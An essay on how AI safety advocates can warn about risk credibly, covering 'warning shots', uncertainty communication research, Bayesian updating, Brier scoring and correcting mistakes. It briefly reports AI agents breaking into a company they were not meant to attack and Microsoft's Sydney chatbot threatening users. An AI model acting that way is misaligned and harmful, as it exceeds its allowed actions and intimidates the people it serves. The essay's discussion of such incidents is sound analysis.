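Many people who worry about AI have hoped for a "warning shot", a failure bad enough to alarm people but too small to ruin them. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* argues that such an event would probably not look alarming, because an early attempt at harm is likely to be incompetent. Its main example is Sydney, the personality of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023. People knew that Sydney couldn't carry out the threats, so they shared them as jokes and got used to them.

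Near misses are just as ambiguous. Commanders almost fired nuclear weapons more than once during the Cold War. Some people conclude from this that the world was lucky, while others conclude that the danger was never great, because no city was destroyed. Campaigners therefore can't count on an incident alone to convince people of the danger.

Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, calls it a fantasy that small disasters will bring AI safety campaigners easy support. The Engagious focus groups fit her view fairly well, since most participants were unaware of the break-in at Hugging Face until the researchers described it.

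The case for using small failures is stronger when somebody is ready to investigate them. *Will there be warning shots?* cites the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers worked out what had gone wrong, and six of the next seven Apollo missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. American investigators also study every plane crash closely, which has helped keep fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. In both cases, experts already understood the machines well enough to learn from a single failure.

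Rather than shout "wolf" or stay silent, the shepherds would do better to say they have found a very small wolf and explain why they expect bigger ones. One reader of the essay suggested calling on the village to prepare for a real wolf. This keeps the claim about the present accurate, so a villager who arrives to find a chihuahua has no reason to feel cheated.

How much the small wolf should worry the village depends on how much likelier the sighting is if large wolves are coming. Suppose a listener gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance, and then hears of an incident that is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Her estimate should rise to

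(0.05 × 2) / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

That is worth telling her, but it is far from proof. Agents that broke into a company nobody meant them to attack are reasonable evidence about loss of control, because the feared catastrophe involves the same kind of behaviour. A parody video of a politician doesn't involve that behaviour, so it isn't evidence about loss of control even if it fools many people.

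### Saying how sure you are

Many experts fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look weak. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested this on 10,519 people using statistics about COVID-19. Showing a range instead of a single figure may have made people trust the number slightly less, but it had no effect on how much they trusted the source.

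People's politics may affect their reactions to stated uncertainty less than expected. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website, with topics that included climate change and immigration. Readers' existing beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

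Some studies have found that admitting uncertainty can make some people trust officials less. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews research on how people react when officials give a range for an environmental health risk. In an early study, most people took the range as a sign of honesty. In a similar follow-up, opinion on honesty divided evenly, about a third thought the range made the government seem less competent, and about 40% thought the government wasn't telling the truth. Across the studies, between 25% and 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

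The review also describes small focus groups in which women saw a graph of how much breast screening reduces deaths. Showing the uncertainty confused the less educated groups and lowered their trust in the information, while the more educated groups mostly wanted to see it. A campaigner who explains a probability badly could therefore lose the trust of the people who most need a clear warning.

Claiming false certainty seems to do more damage than admitting uncertainty once people find out. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 328 British adults to read either a certain or an uncertain government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. Everyone then read information that conflicted with the announcement. Trust in the government and intention to be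 vaccinated both fell more among people who had read the certain version. The gap in intention was about a third of a standard deviation (plausible range 0.12 to 0.56).

This experiment comes close to testing the argument about exaggeration, because people heard an overconfident claim, saw it contradicted and then trusted the speaker less. But both messages were about the same vaccines, so it did not test whether people would also trust the speaker less on other subjects. If certainty had first raised people's confidence, a larger fall might also leave it no lower in the end.

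Stating a probability also seems to protect a speaker when the harm doesn't happen. Caviola and colleagues found that when a warning didn't come true, people trusted the person who gave it more and blamed them less if that person had said how likely the harm was. LeClerc and Joslyn's volunteers also followed advice about icy roads better when they knew the probability of freezing.

One campaigner, replying to Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, doubted that hedged language could ever win urgent political action. He thought catastrophe was about 90% likely and said so, partly because he had found many people willing to accept a 10% chance of extinction. Giving the 90% figure is honest if he believes it, but someone who believes 10% can't honestly use his figure to get a stronger reaction. Listeners who shrug at 10% may have understood the estimate and still be willing to accept the risk.

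### Dates and scored records

Warnings about a danger at an unknown point are harder to judge than predictions with a date, which listeners can check once the date passes. In an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), a doctor tells a patient not to try 100 mg of an experimental drug, because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. If he keeps raising the dose and the doctor keeps objecting, she will look foolish every time until a dose harms him.

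Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that no dose up to 1,000 mg is harmful. Otherwise, the harm will start at one of the ten steps of 100 mg, each equally likely. At the beginning, the first dose has a 5% chance of hurting the patient. After he has safely taken 500 mg, the chance that any dose in the range is harmful has fallen from 50% to 33%. But the chance that the next step will hurt him has risen to

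0.05 / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 6.7%

The patient is right to take the doctor's general theory less seriously, even though the doctor is right to be slightly more worried about the next dose. People who see one AI model after another released without disaster may be in a similar position. How similar depends on how they divide their belief between the view that disaster will never happen and the view that it just hasn't happened yet.

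Hastings-Woodhouse advises AI safety advocates to make fewer and less specific forecasts about when dangerous AI will arrive, and to plan for an early date without predicting one. This would give critics fewer failed predictions to cite, but it would also give honest listeners less information. Her other advice, which avoids this problem, is to stress the uncertainty in any date and to present strict rules as protection against a possible catastrophe, not a certain one.

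A better compromise might be to give probabilities for several dates. Someone could put the chance of catastrophe at 3% by 2030 and 15% by 2040. She would not be wrong if 2030 passed without one, but listeners could see whether she kept moving the dates back. Warnings about near-term harms can be more precise, since a forecast such as "youth employment in these occupations will fall by 10% within two years" can be proved wrong.

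The Brier score is the usual way to score the records that Grace wants people to keep. It squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 10% chance to an event that didn't happen scores 0.01, while someone who gave it 90% scores 0.81.

Scoring forecasts is a good way to detect wild overconfidence, but it is slow to detect moderate exaggeration of rare events. If such events happen 2% of the time, a forecaster who always says 2% will have an average score of about 0.020, and one who always says 10% will average 0.026. Forecasters may also choose easy questions.

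Audiences show little sign of rewarding good forecasting records. One of Grace's readers was surprised that people who make fortunes betting correctly on military events don't get more prestigious consulting jobs. The residents in the tornado surveys had no idea how often their local warnings were wrong, even though the figures existed. A record may be most useful for answering critics. A researcher who can produce all forty of her forecasts is harder to discredit with the two that failed.

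### Admitting mistakes

In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, Mackie (2023) advises agencies to give people information after a false alarm or a near miss, because people are then more willing to accept repeated ones. Eiser and White's result for an openly admitted false alarm is consistent with this advice. However, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported in 2023 that corrections by news outlets made readers' beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet.

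These results may be compatible, because a correction has different effects on people who had noticed the mistake and people who hadn't. Take the listener who began with 80% trust in an AI researcher and dropped to 60% after one failed prediction. Suppose she thinks that a reliable researcher would publicly admit such a failure 60% of the time and an alarmist 40% of the time. If he admits it, her trust becomes

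(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 69%

If the researcher says nothing, her trust in him falls to 50%. Her neighbour had missed the failure and still trusted him at 80%. The correction tells the neighbour about the failure, so her trust drops to 69% as well.

A speaker who cares only about his reputation should therefore correct the errors everyone has noticed and keep quiet about the rest. A dishonest speaker would do the same, so people have good reason to give more credit for a correction nobody demanded. Nobody seems to have measured how Karen Hao's correction of her water comparison affected her readers' trust, but it leaves people with less excuse for repeating the original figure.

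Quietly deleting a claim is worse than either choice. If StopAI removed its claim about extinction from its website without explanation, as critics allege, it gave up the credit for admitting the error and left the critics to announce it.

### Keeping present and future claims apart

If distrust spreads because listeners judge everything a speaker says together, separating the claims might help. There is some evidence that bad communication on one subject can weaken belief in claims about other subjects. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand, and about 61% felt that important information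 was missing, including information about uncertainties and harms.

These people were explaining their own doubts, and some may have disliked vaccines before the pandemic. Vaccines also have more in common with each other than deepfakes have with superintelligence. But the complaint about missing information suggests that speakers can lose trust by leaving out qualifications, even if everything they say is true.

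Separate labels are unlikely to be enough to stop distrust of one warning from spreading to another, since distrust of one drone spread to others that looked different. A careful listener should care more about whether the claims rest on the same evidence.

A speaker can tell listeners when two of his warnings rest on different evidence. Someone who predicts that AI will close half the country's call centres could add that his fear of losing control of AI comes from experiments on how models behave, and would stand even if the call centres stayed open. If the two claims do share evidence, he should say so and accept that if one fails, the other is weaker. Researchers could easily test whether this explanation preserves trust by giving two audiences the same failed prediction and only one of them the explanation, but no such experiment seems to exist.
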